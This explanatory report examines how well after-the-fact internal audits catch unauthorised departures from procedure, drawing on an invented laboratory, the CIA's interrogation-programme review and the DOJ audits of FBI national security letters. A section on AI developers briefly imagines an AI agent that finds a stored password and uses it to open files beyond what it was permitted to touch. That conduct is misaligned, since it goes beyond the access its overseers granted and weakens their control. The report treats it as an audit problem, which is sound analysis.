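# How well after-the-fact internal audits detect unauthorised departures from approved procedures

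## What an after-the-fact audit is and what it has to detect

An after-the-fact internal audit is a review in which an organisation's own auditors compare what its staff did over some past period with what its rules allowed at the time. Ministries, banks and listed companies run them routinely, and most of what they find is minor, such as invoices without a second signature or passwords nobody changed. It is harder to find out whether anyone inside the organisation did something serious that nobody with authority had approved, especially where the work is secret, because few outsiders are in a position to notice and complain. This report covers how often audits detect such acts and what their success depends on.

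### Approved procedures and departures

An approved procedure is a rule, limit or sequence of steps that someone with the authority to do so has adopted for an activity. A departure is an act or practice that an approved procedure forbids or does not cover, and that nobody with authority permitted. Suppose a government laboratory keeps a dangerous toxin in a locked store. Its approved procedure requires two people to be present whenever anyone opens the store, and both must sign a paper log. Only the director, who adopted the procedure, can waive it. A night-shift technician who opens the store alone without a waiver has departed from the procedure.

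An action that a procedure "does not cover" is a departure only where the procedure lists what staff may do and anything else needs approval, as in handling toxins or interrogating prisoners. Staff in any workplace also do things that no procedure mentions, such as making coffee, and these are not departures. But in work that requires approval, a method that no document mentions is as unauthorised as one that a document forbids, though this is much harder to prove.

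An honest error can look the same in the records as an unauthorised departure. Suppose both technicians are in the room and one forgets to sign. The log shows a single signature, just as it would if she had been absent. She meant to follow the procedure, whereas in a departure someone chooses to work in another way, though not necessarily in bad faith or with knowledge of the rule. An untrained technician may open the store alone every night without knowing that the procedure forbids it. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) defines a finding as the determination that a gap exists between the audit's criteria and the condition of the activity under review, which covers both a slip and a year-long workaround. An auditor can therefore report the gap correctly without establishing which of the two it was.

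A practice can be harmful without being an unauthorised departure. If the director signs a waiver that lets the night shift work alone, and the toxin then poisons someone, the practice was dangerous and perhaps reckless, but the director had authorised it. Auditors can still criticise it on other grounds. *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's standards for government auditors, separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. In a design deficiency, the control works exactly as intended and still misses its objective. In an operating deficiency, the design is sound but people do not follow it, or lack the competence or authority to carry it out. Departures mostly surface as operating deficiencies. The distinction can matter a great deal, as in the CIA inspector general's 2004 review of the agency's interrogation programme, which had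 to separate methods that lawyers had cleared from methods that nobody had cleared.

When a procedure changes, the benchmark for any act is the version in force on the day of the act. If the director raises the requirement from two people to three in July, June's openings with two people remain compliant. June's solitary openings remain departures even if she abolishes the requirement in July. The auditor therefore needs dated versions of the procedure and a dated record of every waiver. If an organisation overwrites its policy page without keeping the old versions, the auditor has no benchmark for earlier acts.

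### How an audit differs from its neighbours

Live monitoring takes place during the conduct and can stop it, as a guard at the store's door might. An auditor arrives months later and can only establish what happened. Monitoring can still affect the audit, because GAO lets auditors reduce their own compliance tests when they have good evidence that the organisation's controls already prevent or detect breaches. This is a sensible way to save work, but an auditor who relies too readily on the monitoring will tend to miss whatever it missed.

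A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves under test conditions. It provides little evidence of whether the company followed its own rules when it ran the test or acted on the result. In December 2025, Gomez, Buick and colleagues observed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers commission outside evaluations of particular capabilities and safeguards, but found little evidence that anyone was checking organisational controls or compliance with the developers' own safety policies.

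Internal and external audits differ in whom they serve. Internal auditors work for the organisation's own board and management. A company can hire an outside firm to do its internal audit, and the IIA's standards still apply to that firm. External auditors give assurance that outsiders such as regulators and shareholders can use. Their profession allows them to rely on internal audit only in "very limited" ways, according to *Unpicking the three lines*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes external audits of AI developers, in which third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and assess its practices against relevant standards.

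Criminal investigators look into whether someone broke the law, and a court decides. Auditors have a more limited role. If they find signs of fraud that matter to the audit, GAO expects them to extend their work far enough to judge whether fraud has likely occurred, but it says that determining whether an act is fraud is "beyond auditors' professional responsibility". Most departures would not interest a prosecutor anyway. The IIA defines fraud as involving deceit or a violation of trust for unjust or illegal advantage, and a technician who opens a store alone to get home earlier gains very little.

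### The three lines, and inspectors general

Organisations usually explain the place of internal audit with the "three lines" model, which developed in finance. By 2003 the UK's Financial Services Authority had noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a short history of the model by the risk-software vendor Protecht. The IIA (2020) later reworked the model and dropped the word "defence".

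The first line is the staff and managers who do the work, such as the laboratory's technicians and their shift supervisor. The second line is the specialists in risk, compliance and security who set expectations and check whether the first line meets them, such as the laboratory's safety officer. Internal audit is the third line. Some companies divide the lines differently, but they still separate doing the work, checking it and independently reviewing it. ICAEW reports that Unilever, for example, treats its local audit teams as the third line and its corporate audit team as a fourth.

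Independence from management distinguishes the third line from the second. According to the IIA, even a compliance officer who reports directly to the board is never fully independent from management, because compliance work is part of how management makes decisions. Internal auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires the head of the audit function (the chief audit executive), approves the audit plan, and can meet the chief audit executive without managers present. The IIA also expects auditors to have unfettered access to the people, resources and data they need, and to decline to give assurance on activities that they run or have recently run. If a senior manager's conduct breaches the organisation's ethical expectations, the IIA's standards direct the chief audit executive to report it to the board; without that route, an auditor might have to report a workaround to the person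 who ordered it.

The IIA replaced its paper on the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026. The core structure is unchanged, though the new text has more on coordination between the lines (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) explains that independence does not mean complete isolation. Protecht is warier of the companion statement on risk management, which describes a broad range of internal audit work in areas that second-line staff often handle. Protecht thinks safeguards help but do not remove every worry about auditors reviewing their own work. None of this binds an organisation without an internal audit function, and the IIA acknowledges that not every organisation has to have one.

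The nearest equivalent in government is an inspector general, an official inside a public body who audits and investigates it and has some legal independence from its management. The main US statute is the Inspector General Act of 1978. The office both audits programmes and investigates individual misconduct, jobs that companies often keep separate. GAO notes that the legislation also requires inspectors general to ensure that non-federal auditors follow GAO's standards when they audit federal bodies. Being insiders gives reason to doubt their independence, but it also gives them access to secret work that outsiders would rarely be allowed to examine, which is why much of the public evidence on audits of such work comes from their offices.

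### An audit from start to finish

The invented laboratory can now have its audit.

The trigger is whatever starts the audit: a tip, a self-report, a disclosure from outside, or a scheduled date. Here it is an unsigned note to the laboratory's audit office. The writer claims that the night shift opens the toxin store with one person present and fills in the second signature later.

Next the auditors set the scope, meaning the records, people and periods the audit covers. They choose the toxin store, the night shift, and January to June. The day shift does the same thing at another store across the courtyard, but the audit will not detect this, however well the auditors work, because that store is outside the scope. GAO's standards allow such limits. Under them, auditors identify the provisions that matter to the audit's objectives, assess the risk that someone breached them, and aim for "reasonable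 assurance" of detecting breaches, which does not guarantee finding them all.

The benchmark, which auditors call "criteria", is the two-person procedure as it stood between January and June, together with any waivers. The director's office confirms that it issued none. The IIA's standards place both scope and criteria in the planning stage, before anyone gathers evidence, so a poor choice of either affects the rest of the audit unless the evidence prompts the auditors to reconsider it.

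The paper log lists 212 openings, each with two signatures. The auditors would have reported full compliance if they had checked only the log. But the door also has an electronic badge reader, whose data the technicians cannot edit, and it recorded only one person entering for 31 of those openings.

In interviews, two technicians say their supervisor told them to sign for each other when the shift was short-staffed. The supervisor agrees and adds that the safety officer knew, which the safety officer denies. The auditors cannot settle that dispute, but they do not need to for the audit, because neither the supervisor nor the safety officer had the power to grant a waiver.

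A finding in government auditing has four elements: the condition (what happened), the criteria (what should have happened), the cause and the effect. In the draft finding, the condition is 31 openings with only one person present, the criterion is the two-person procedure, the cause is short staffing and the supervisor's instruction, and the effect is a period in which one person could have removed toxin unseen.

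Management then replies that the badge reader was faulty on some nights, and maintenance records confirm this for nine of the openings. The auditors remove those nine and keep 22. In this case the reply corrected a mistake, though a reply can also be a formality or a chance for managers to water down the findings.

The report and its recommendations go to the director and the ministry's audit committee. The auditors return later to confirm that the laboratory has carried out the recommendations.

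Without a badge reader, the auditors would have had to decide how to handle the missing evidence, a choice that recurs in real cases. GAO allows auditors who expect too little evidence to revise their objectives, change the scope or look for other evidence. It also tells them to consider whether the evidence is missing because of a weakness in the organisation's controls, which could itself be the basis of a finding. If the auditors only narrowed the scope, the problem would go unrecorded, whereas reporting that the laboratory cannot show who entered its toxin store would record the weakness, even though the departure itself would remain undetected.

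### Five premises

The case for relying on such audits to catch departures rests on five premises:

1. The rule was clear enough to break.
2. The departure left records.
3. People who know about it will say so.
4. The auditor looks where the departure is.
5. The auditor can obtain the evidence and report it.

Detection fails if any one of these conditions is not met. In the laboratory, if the procedure had called only for "adequate supervision", the auditors would have had nothing definite to compare with the badge data. The log showed no problems on its own, so they also needed the badge reader. There might have been no audit without the note. Nobody checked the day shift, so any departures there went undetected. A director could also have ended the audit by withholding the badge data on security grounds.

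The chance that an audit detects a given departure is the product of the probabilities of the five premises, each conditional on the earlier ones holding. As an illustration, if each probability is 0.9, the product is about 0.59, and if each is 0.8, it is about 0.33. So an audit can be fairly good at every stage and still miss most of what it was meant to find. The probabilities have to be conditional because failures tend to occur together. People who want to hide a practice keep quiet about it and also keep it out of the records, so an average across all departures will overstate the audit's chance of detecting deliberately concealed ones.

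A full enough record can sometimes make up for silent staff, but an audit has to establish both that a departure happened and that nobody with authority permitted it. Records are often good evidence of the event but poor evidence that no permission existed, especially where managers give permission by word of mouth. The badge data showed 22 solitary entries, but the technicians had to explain whose idea they were.

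### Two kinds of departure at AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI models have approved procedures too. The best known are their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the tests, safeguards and approvals a model needs. Departures from procedure at such a company come in two kinds, and the premises apply differently to each. Gomez and colleagues list both kinds, internal misuse and harmful actions by autonomous systems, among the dangers that advanced models may pose before public release.

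In one kind of departure, staff or managers bypass a policy. For example, a manager lets employees use a new model before the required tests are complete, or an engineer switches off a safeguard to meet a deadline. As in the laboratory case, colleagues may know what happened and may tell the auditor, and there are messages and approval forms to examine. The people under review may have reasons to keep the auditor from speaking to those colleagues or seeing those records.

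The other kind of departure involves an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks of many steps on a computer with some freedom over how. For example, an agent with permission to edit one set of files might find a stored password and use it to open another set. No employee chose this, and possibly none noticed. It is still a departure, because the definition depends on what someone had permitted, whatever the motive. If the developer keeps transcripts (the stored record of what a model wrote and did in one run), the auditor may have a fuller account of the agent's actions than any paper log could give, but spread over more runs than a person could read. The auditor also has no witness to the agent's reasons. The model can answer questions afterwards, but it generates those answers anew, and they need not match whatever produced the earlier behaviour.

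It can also be hard to establish what the agent was allowed to do. Its written instructions, its technical access and the company's policy may all differ, and a password can work without the agent being authorised to use it. An employee's departure from policy may look like the agent's. Suppose an engineer, against company policy, gives an agent access to a restricted system and tells it to use whatever it needs, and the agent does so. An auditor who reads only the transcript will see the agent using a system that policy bars it from, and may miss that the engineer was the one who departed from policy.

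## Establishing that a practice was not authorised

In the invented laboratory, the auditors needed only one enquiry to establish that nobody had authorised the solitary openings. Authorisation was much harder to establish in the CIA's interrogation programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Permission could come from Justice Department lawyers, the agency's own lawyers or a headquarters unit, and some of it was given orally. John Helgerson, then the CIA's inspector general, had to work out what staff at secret sites had been allowed to do. His office's report, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*, is dated 7 May 2004 and is usually known as the Special Review.

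### How the review began

The CIA had been using coercive techniques since August 2002, first on Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. Helgerson's office heard about the programme in November, when the deputy director for operations told it that the agency's Counterterrorist Center was detaining and interrogating suspected terrorists abroad, and that he had just sent a team to investigate an incident. Gul Rahman, a detainee, died in CIA custody that month. In its comments on a later Senate study, the CIA (2013) conceded that it took his death to focus management's attention.

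In January 2003 the same official passed on allegations that staff at another site had used unauthorised techniques on a detainee, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked for an investigation. Separately, the office learned that some employees feared that activities at an overseas site might violate human rights. It opened its review that month.

The directorate under review supplied two of the three triggers. This counts in its favour, but it also means the inspector general learned of the programme when managers chose to tell him. The al-Nashiri allegations had started lower down, with newly arrived officers on temporary duty who heard what had happened and told headquarters.

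The review covered September 2001 to mid-October 2003. It left out renditions (transfers of prisoners between countries) and interrogations that the CIA conducted jointly with the US military. In a covering letter of 17 May 2004, the CIA Inspector General added that the review did not cover the deaths of two detainees in Iraq, which were under separate investigation.

According to *Procedures and Resources*, an appendix to the CIA Inspector General's review, the deputy inspector general led a team of twelve that included three investigators, two inspectors and one auditor. The team asked the relevant parts of the agency for everything on the treatment and interrogation of anyone held by or for the CIA since the attacks, and received over 38,000 pages. They conducted more than 100 interviews, including with the director of central intelligence and the general counsel, and interviewed several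 people again as new information came in. They also visited the interrogation sites and watched videotapes of interrogations.

### What the team found

The results varied considerably by site. Where the agency held its most important prisoners, the team found few deviations from approved procedures, with "one notable exception". Elsewhere, especially in the early months, staff had too little guidance and support, and the CIA Inspector General concluded that they had used "unauthorized, improvised, inhumane, and undocumented" techniques. Quoting only the first finding makes the programme look much better controlled than it was.

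The most serious allegation about al-Nashiri proved well founded. Around the end of 2002, an officer sent from headquarters to question him frightened him with an unloaded handgun and, probably on the same day, with a running power drill. The officer was a "debriefer", the agency's term for someone who only asks questions, and had neither an interrogator's training nor authorisation to use coercive techniques. He had discussed the gun with a colleague beforehand and obtained consent for the drill, but neither of them asked headquarters or reported it afterwards. Helgerson's office investigated and referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute in September 2003.

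The debriefer told the team that he had based the idea on a mock execution he had taken part in at another site the previous autumn. Other officers then admitted that they had taken part in or heard of such incidents. One said he had told a colleague not to do it again.

The team also heard about threats against detainees' families, smoke, painful stress positions, pressure on the arteries of the neck, cold, dousing with water, and a rough way of moving detainees that staff called the "hard takedown". It could not establish all of these. Several of the lesser allegations about al-Nashiri's treatment were disputed or too ambiguous for the team to determine the facts authoritatively. Helgerson's office recorded these allegations but did not investigate them separately, so they were detected only in a loose sense.

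### The waterboard and the tapes

The team had a detailed written description with which to compare the practice of waterboarding, which produces the sensation of drowning. Justice Department lawyers had cleared waterboarding and nine other techniques on 1 August 2002, relying on facts that the CIA gave them. The CIA said that interrogators would apply water to a cloth in a controlled manner, usually from a canteen cup or small watering can, that they would restrict the detainee's breathing for 20 to 40 seconds, and that repetition would "not be substantial".

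The team found that interrogators had instead poured large volumes of water continuously. They poured water on Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002 and on Khalid Shaykh Muhammad, another al-Qaeda prisoner, 183 times in March 2003. A single session could include many pourings. Most of those on Abu Zubaydah lasted less than ten seconds, which was under the described duration, but the volume and frequency exceeded what had been described. One of the psychologists who carried out the interrogations acknowledged that the method differed from the one used in military training, on which the CIA had modelled its proposal, and explained that the agency's version was "for real".

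Part of this evidence came from 92 videotapes, 12 of which showed coercive techniques. A lawyer from the CIA general counsel's office had watched them in November and December 2002 to check them against the Justice Department's opinion and the agency's written record. He reported no deviation from either. In May 2003 the team of CIA Inspector General Helgerson reviewed the tapes, logs and cables, and Helgerson reported that the technique on the tapes differed from the one described in the opinion.

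Two reviewers therefore reached opposite conclusions from the same tapes and written benchmark, about six months apart. Perhaps the lawyer checked only that each technique was on the approved list, while the team also checked how interrogators carried it out. The lawyer also came from the office that had obtained the opinion and had been advising the programme on it, so he was not well placed to find that the advice had failed. If the inspector general had accepted the lawyer's earlier check, he would have missed the clearest departure from a written permission in the programme.

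Of the 92 tapes, 11 were blank, two more were blank except for a minute or two, and two were broken. The team compared the tapes with the logs and cables and found that the recordings were missing a 21-hour period that included two waterboard sessions. It could detect this gap only because other records of those hours existed. They also could not have shown the sessions of March 2003, because the lawyer had finished watching the tapes by December 2002, so the count of 183 must rest on other evidence.

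In 2005 the CIA destroyed the tapes over the objections of the White House counsel and the director of national intelligence, according to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014). The prosecutor John Durham led a criminal investigation into the destruction, which the attorney general widened in August 2009 to include incidents such as the one with the gun and drill, according to the ACLU's *Document day gun and drill incident* (2010). The psychologist's admission that the method differed gives some independent support to the finding of Helgerson's team, but nobody can now repeat the team's comparison or settle the disagreement with the lawyer by watching the tapes again.

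### Why the rules were hard to pin down

The director of central intelligence signed formal guidelines on interrogation on 28 January 2003. By then, many of the acts that Helgerson's office called unauthorised had taken place, which raises the question of what rule they had broken.

The rule in force before January 2003 seems to have been unwritten or only partly written. The Counterterrorist Center already required field staff to get approval from headquarters before using any of the coercive techniques, and the January guidelines formalised that practice. Under such a rule, a coercive method that headquarters had never considered was unauthorised by default. But officers may not have known this. According to the CIA Inspector General, before the guidelines the Center and the agency's lawyers gave guidance case by case, by cable, e-mail or word of mouth. Management did not ask interrogators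 to sign that they had read or understood it, and kept no comprehensive record of whom it had briefed. An officer could claim that nobody had told him, and an auditor would often have been unable to show otherwise.

Whether an officer knew the rule affects whom auditors should blame. The officer who pressed on a detainee's neck in July 2002 said that until recently nobody had instructed him how to conduct interrogations. Helgerson's office attributed the improvised methods at one site largely to unclear guidance and too little attention from headquarters.

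The January guidelines also left gaps. They allowed staff to use only "permissible" techniques unless headquarters approved something else. Permissible techniques included "standard" ones, defined as those without significant physical or psychological pressure, and the examples given were expressly not exhaustive. The guidelines did not specifically prohibit improvisation. A lawyer at the Counterterrorist Center maintained that nobody could go beyond the named standard techniques without approval from headquarters, but an interrogator might honestly have read the guidelines differently. Helgerson's office judged that they still left substantial room for misinterpretation and did not cover all of the agency's interrogations.

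Officers who asked headquarters for authority did not always get a clear answer. In the summer of 2002 an officer requested authority for a plan that included making a detainee cold with an air conditioner and by taking away blankets. The Center's lawyers replied that the officer must use caution so that the discomfort did not lead to serious illness "or worse". An interrogator could easily read this as approval with a warning, but an auditor would still have to decide whether it authorised the practice.

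Different offices also listed different measures. The January guidelines mentioned neither cold nor dousing with water. The agency's medical office included both as standard measures in its draft guidelines of September 2003. Those guidelines had been kept as drafts since April on the advice of the Center's lawyers, and a draft from the medical office probably could not authorise anything.

### Four kinds of departure

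Sorting the findings by why the act was unauthorised is useful because each reason requires different proof. An act may be forbidden, exceed a permission, fall outside every rule, or have been permitted by someone without the authority to do so.

The killing at Asadabad, an American base in Afghanistan, was one of the forbidden acts. In June 2003 a CIA contractor allegedly beat a detainee there with a large metal flashlight, and the man died after four days in detention. Neither the contractor nor his supervisor had the training or authorisation to conduct interrogations, and no version of the guidance could be read as allowing a beating. Helgerson's office and the Justice Department still had to establish who did what, but they did not need to interpret a rule first.

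Interrogators had approval for waterboarding but exceeded it by using the technique in a way that the approval did not describe. An auditor can make such a finding only if the permission is precise, and this one included details as small as the watering can. An auditor can also use a precise permission to clear people. The CIA had told the Justice Department that sleep deprivation could last up to 264 hours (11 days), so the interrogators who kept Khalid Shaykh Muhammad awake for 180 hours were within the permission on duration at least, whatever harm they did.

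Someone who has exceeded a permission can also go back to whoever gave it for approval. On 29 July 2003 the CIA's director and general counsel briefed senior officials, and the attorney general confirmed that the Justice Department approved of the expanded use of the techniques, including repeated waterboarding. If this was a new permission, it came too late to cover the agency's conduct in August 2002 or March 2003. But the attorney general reportedly also affirmed that the agency's conduct had been within the original opinion all along. An auditor inside the CIA is poorly placed to overrule that interpretation, because it came from the head of the department that wrote the opinion.

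Helgerson reported the affirmation but still concluded that interrogators had used the waterboard in a way that was inconsistent with the written opinion. He also noted that the agency had neither sought nor received a signed update. An official's later assurance that he would have approved a practice deserves little weight when the written text contradicts it, and here the record was also thin. The account of the July meeting came from a memorandum by the CIA's own general counsel. The attorney general had heard that the agency had used the waterboard 119 times on one person, whereas Helgerson's office counted 183. The two figures may reflect different ways of counting, but if not, the attorney general approved less use of the waterboard than had taken place. The review still had some effect. The CIA briefly suspended its interrogations in 2004 until Justice Department lawyers reaffirmed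 their approval, according to KPBS's *CIA Under Scrutiny As Prosecutor Leads Abuse Inquiry*.

Many of the lesser findings concern acts that no rule specifically covered. The hard takedown is typical. The guidelines required advance approval for physical techniques but did not name this one. One officer had never discussed it with his managers and assumed they knew about it. Another believed it was authorised and too minor to need approval from headquarters. An auditor can call it unauthorised under the general requirement for approval, but this finding is weaker than the one on waterboarding because it depends on how much force an act must involve to count as a technique.

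An unauthorised act can also become authorised later. Staff at one site had been dousing detainees with water since early 2003. In April and May, field staff asked headquarters for permission to douse particular detainees. When one interrogator requested guidelines, headquarters set conditions on the room's temperature and where the detainee must lie. Someone who doused a detainee in February may have had no permission to do what a colleague could do with approval in May.

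In the gun and drill case, the debriefer had the consent of a colleague who lacked the authority to give it. He also relied on precedent, arguing that he did not need to notify headquarters because staff had openly discussed the earlier mock execution and nobody had reported that one either. Interviews can badly mislead an auditor in such a case, because everyone at the site may sincerely say that the act was approved. The auditor needs to know who was allowed to approve what, and the CIA's informal early guidance made that hard to reconstruct.

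The same incident could go under two other headings. The debriefer's conduct was forbidden because he was not authorised to use coercive techniques on anyone, and his method was not covered because the guidance of the time did not mention props that imply a physical threat. The rule about who could use coercion was much easier to apply than the rules about methods. If the team had looked only at rules about methods, it might have ended up arguing about props.

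### The Senate study as a check

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to examine the same programme, partly in response to the destruction of the tapes. The committee's chairman, Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, described a review that took five and a half years and produced a classified report of 6,700 pages. The committee had access to about six million pages of records, roughly 160 times what Helgerson's team had received.

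The Senate Intelligence Committee counted at least 17 detainees on whom CIA staff had used coercive techniques without authorisation from headquarters, in its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The agency's own cables recorded the incidents, and supervisors at headquarters had recognised some of them as improper at the time. Helgerson's office had reported that staff used techniques without authorisation, but not on how many detainees. Producing a count requires matching each recorded use of a technique with an approval for that detainee, which takes a nearly complete set of cables and a lot of time.

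The committee also reported practices not named in any legible heading of the Special Review. According to the U.S. Senate study, at least five detainees underwent rectal rehydration or feeding without documented medical necessity. The study also describes ice-water baths, which Helgerson's team had come close to identifying, since one of its sources had called dousing a "cold water bath". The committee also found that the CIA had told its staff to put Abu Zubaydah's interrogation ahead of his medical care, contrary to what the agency had told the Justice Department. If the department's approval depended on those assurances, this too exceeded the approval, and an auditor could find that only by comparing the agency's instructions to staff with its statements to the lawyers.

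The inspector general had missed only some of what the committee added. The Senate study runs to 2009, more than five years past the end of Helgerson's review, and large parts of the Special Review remain blacked out. The CIA also points out that Helgerson's office had exhaustively examined the conditions at the site where Rahman died, both in the Special Review and in a separate report of April 2005. The comparison therefore cannot give a detection rate, but it shows that the agency's files contained much more than the first audit reported.

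The committee's own work was limited because it interviewed none of the participants. The attorney general had reopened a criminal inquiry in August 2009. *Minority Views of Vice Chairman Chambliss*, by Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, explains that the committee's Republican members withdrew from the study because witnesses would probably decline to talk while the inquiry continued. The CIA listed the lack of interviews among the study's basic flaws.

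That objection has some force against the figure of 17. If headquarters gave some early approvals orally, a search of the documents might count an approved technique as unauthorised. The count would also miss any unauthorised technique that nobody wrote down. Unrecorded approvals cannot explain all 17 cases, because supervisors at headquarters had objected to some of them. The CIA's reply does not settle the rest. Its reviewers wrote that they had no time for a comprehensive fact check, and the committee later revised the draft they were commenting on.

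The CIA agreed that it had been unprepared, that unauthorised, improvised techniques had been used several times in the early months, and that it had fallen short in holding people accountable. Its main complaint was that the committee had judged the whole programme by the mistakes of the first few months, most of which the agency said it had corrected by 2003. This is consistent with Helgerson's finding that guidance improved considerably, but less consistent with the waterboarding of March 2003, which came after the new guidelines, at a site that headquarters was following closely.

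The committee and the CIA disagreed most directly about the inspector general. The committee found that the CIA had impeded his oversight by not briefing him on the programme until after a detainee had died, and later by giving his office inaccurate information during its reviews. The CIA denied resisting oversight, replying that it had referred numerous cases to him and acted on his recommendations. It admitted tensions over the number of investigations and his office's objectivity, but said these had not inhibited his work.

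Both accounts could be partly true. Helgerson may have been free to open any investigation he chose and still have received wrong answers in some of them. His own chronology supports the committee on the late briefing, because the coercive interrogations began in August 2002 and his office learned of the programme in November.

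## What internal records reveal and what they hide

Helgerson's team could spot the gap in the CIA's tapes only because officers had kept other records of the same hours. Most auditors have no tapes and seldom see the conduct itself. They usually rely on written accounts of it, often by the person under review.

How much reliance on internal records limits an audit depends on who made the records and why. The FBI keeps extensive records, some of them solely so that others can check its work, yet the Justice Department's inspector general still found records that were missing, late or wrong. MKULTRA, the CIA's drug-testing programme, is harder to audit because its staff wrote little down and the agency later destroyed files.

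### National security letters

A national security letter is an FBI demand to a company for records about its customers, such as whom they telephoned or where they bank. No judge approves it. The Patriot Act of 2001 lowered the threshold for sending one and extended the power to sign them from senior headquarters officials to the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices. Congress later ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to look for improper or illegal use. The inspector general's first report, *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), covers 2003 to 2005.

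The auditors visited four field offices, in New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco. They read 77 case files and checked 293 letters in them against the statutes, the attorney general's guidelines and the FBI's own policy. They found 22 possible violations in 17 of the files (22%). FBI staff were supposed to report such matters to the bureau's lawyers within 14 days of discovering them, but nobody had reported any of the 22. The entire FBI had reported 26 possible violations over the same three years.

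A small team reviewing 77 files found nearly as many problems as the whole bureau had reported about itself. The auditors chose the files by judgement, not at random, so the 22% is not a precise estimate for the other field offices. But they saw no reason to think the four offices were unusual, and concluded that a significant number of possible violations elsewhere had gone unreported.

The auditors found no intentional violations among the 22. Ten were errors by the companies, which sent records for the wrong telephone number, for example, or for up to 81 days more than the letter had asked for. The FBI had not requested these records, but it had not reported receiving them either. The other twelve were the FBI's own errors. One letter went out 22 days after the authority for the investigation had lapsed, and two letters in a counterintelligence case demanded full credit reports, which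 the law allowed only in terrorism cases. The auditors blamed confusion, and noted that the FBI had issued no comprehensive guidance on which infractions to report until November 2006, more than five years after the Patriot Act. Some infractions probably went unreported because staff did not know they had to report them.

The errors were visible because each letter belonged to a set of documents by different people. A supervisor approved a request, an agent's office sent the letter, and the company replied. In four of the credit cases, supervisors had approved a request for one kind of record, but the office sent a letter demanding another. Seven faulty letters had passed through three levels of supervisory review, although anyone who compared the letter with the approval could have seen the mismatch. Agents did not consistently make that comparison.

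One of the more serious misuses appeared in neither the FBI's count of 26 nor the auditors' count of 22. The FBI's Charlotte office had sent a letter to a university in North Carolina asking for a student's records, including housing and campus health records, though it had no power to obtain them that way. The university refused, and the inspector general learned of the matter from the press.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) followed up on the FBI's corrective measures and extended the examination to 2006. Fine (2008), in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders*, presented the work to Congress as inspector general. By then the FBI had reviewed its own case files, and his office re-checked that review at three field offices. Having different people reread the same files is a good way to test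 the first review, but it can't detect the many FBI requests that never reached the files.

### Requests that bypassed the files

In 2003 the Communications Analysis Unit, a new unit in the FBI's counterterrorism division, began using "exigent letters" to get telephone records. In each letter, the unit told the company that the matter was urgent and that the FBI had already sent a subpoena request to a federal prosecutor's office. The unit sent at least 739 of these letters to three telephone companies between March 2003 and December 2005, asking about some 3,000 phone numbers. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, none of the signers had authority to sign a national security letter, and many of the letters did not concern emergencies.

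The auditors drew 88 exigent letters at random and asked the FBI to match them with any subpoenas or national security letters that had followed. The FBI could not do so reliably because it had kept no log and had left the telephone companies to track whether the legal paperwork arrived. The auditors then checked the supporting documents for the first 25 letters and could not confirm a single case in which a subpoena request had reached a prosecutor before the exigent letter went out. Officials in the unit admitted as much. The letters' wording came from a model that the New York office had used in its criminal investigation of the September 11 hijackers, where subpoenas were the usual route.

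After receiving the records, the FBI often issued a proper national security letter to "cover" them, sometimes many months later. When the unit asked other offices to open an investigation from which such a letter could be issued, it did not always mention that it already had the records. This is the most troublesome part for an auditor, because the resulting file would contain a valid letter with an authorised signature, and an auditor who looked only for those would pass it. The order of events reveals the problem, but to establish that order the auditor needs the date on which the company handed over the data.

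The FBI's national security lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004, and one of them thought it broke the statute. For nearly two years they advised the unit to keep exigent letters for true emergencies and to issue the proper letters promptly. Their warnings were thus in the FBI's own records well before the DOJ Office of the Inspector General published anything. Yet Willie Hulon, who ran the counterterrorism division for part of those two years, later told the office that he had not known exigent letters existed and had "assumed that we were using the NSL legal process" (*Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests*, 2010).

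Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the 2010 review grew out of the two earlier ones. The review found that the letters were the better-documented part of the problem. The three companies had staff on site, and FBI employees had also obtained records through requests made by e-mail, in person, and on pieces of paper, including post-it notes, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The 739 letters are a minimum for one kind of request. They are a poor guide to how often employees asked without a letter, since discarded notes cannot be counted.

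Because so few records were made at the time of a request, an investigator has to rely on surrounding material such as e-mail. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recounts that in November 2006 an FBI lawyer was asking about a "blanket" national security letter (one letter meant to cover a batch of requests) that a senior official had signed. A supervisor in the unit replied by e-mail that another official had signed similar letters, and gave her copies of some of them. The exchange also became evidence of who knew what and when.

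Interviews produced an explanation for the approvals that telephone records could not have shown. The unit's chief, Glenn Rogers, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had approved the letters because one company had accepted them before and an analyst there had assured him they were "approved by the lawyers". He had not asked the FBI's own lawyers. The CIA debriefer with the power drill reasoned similarly, taking an earlier uncorrected incident as permission.

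### The Woods file

The FBI's applications for surveillance warrants should be much easier to audit, because the bureau designed a record for that purpose. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the FBI can ask a special court for permission to search or wiretap a suspected agent of a foreign power. Only the government appears before the court, and the target will usually never learn of the order, so the judge has to rely on the facts the FBI presents.

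In November 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods procedures. The agent in charge of a case must compile a "Woods file" with a document to support every factual claim in the application. The agent then signs a form confirming that each claim is accurate and documented, and a supervisor signs to confirm having checked the file. When the FBI asks to renew the surveillance, the agent must verify the old claims again. The FBI requires applications to be "scrupulously accurate".

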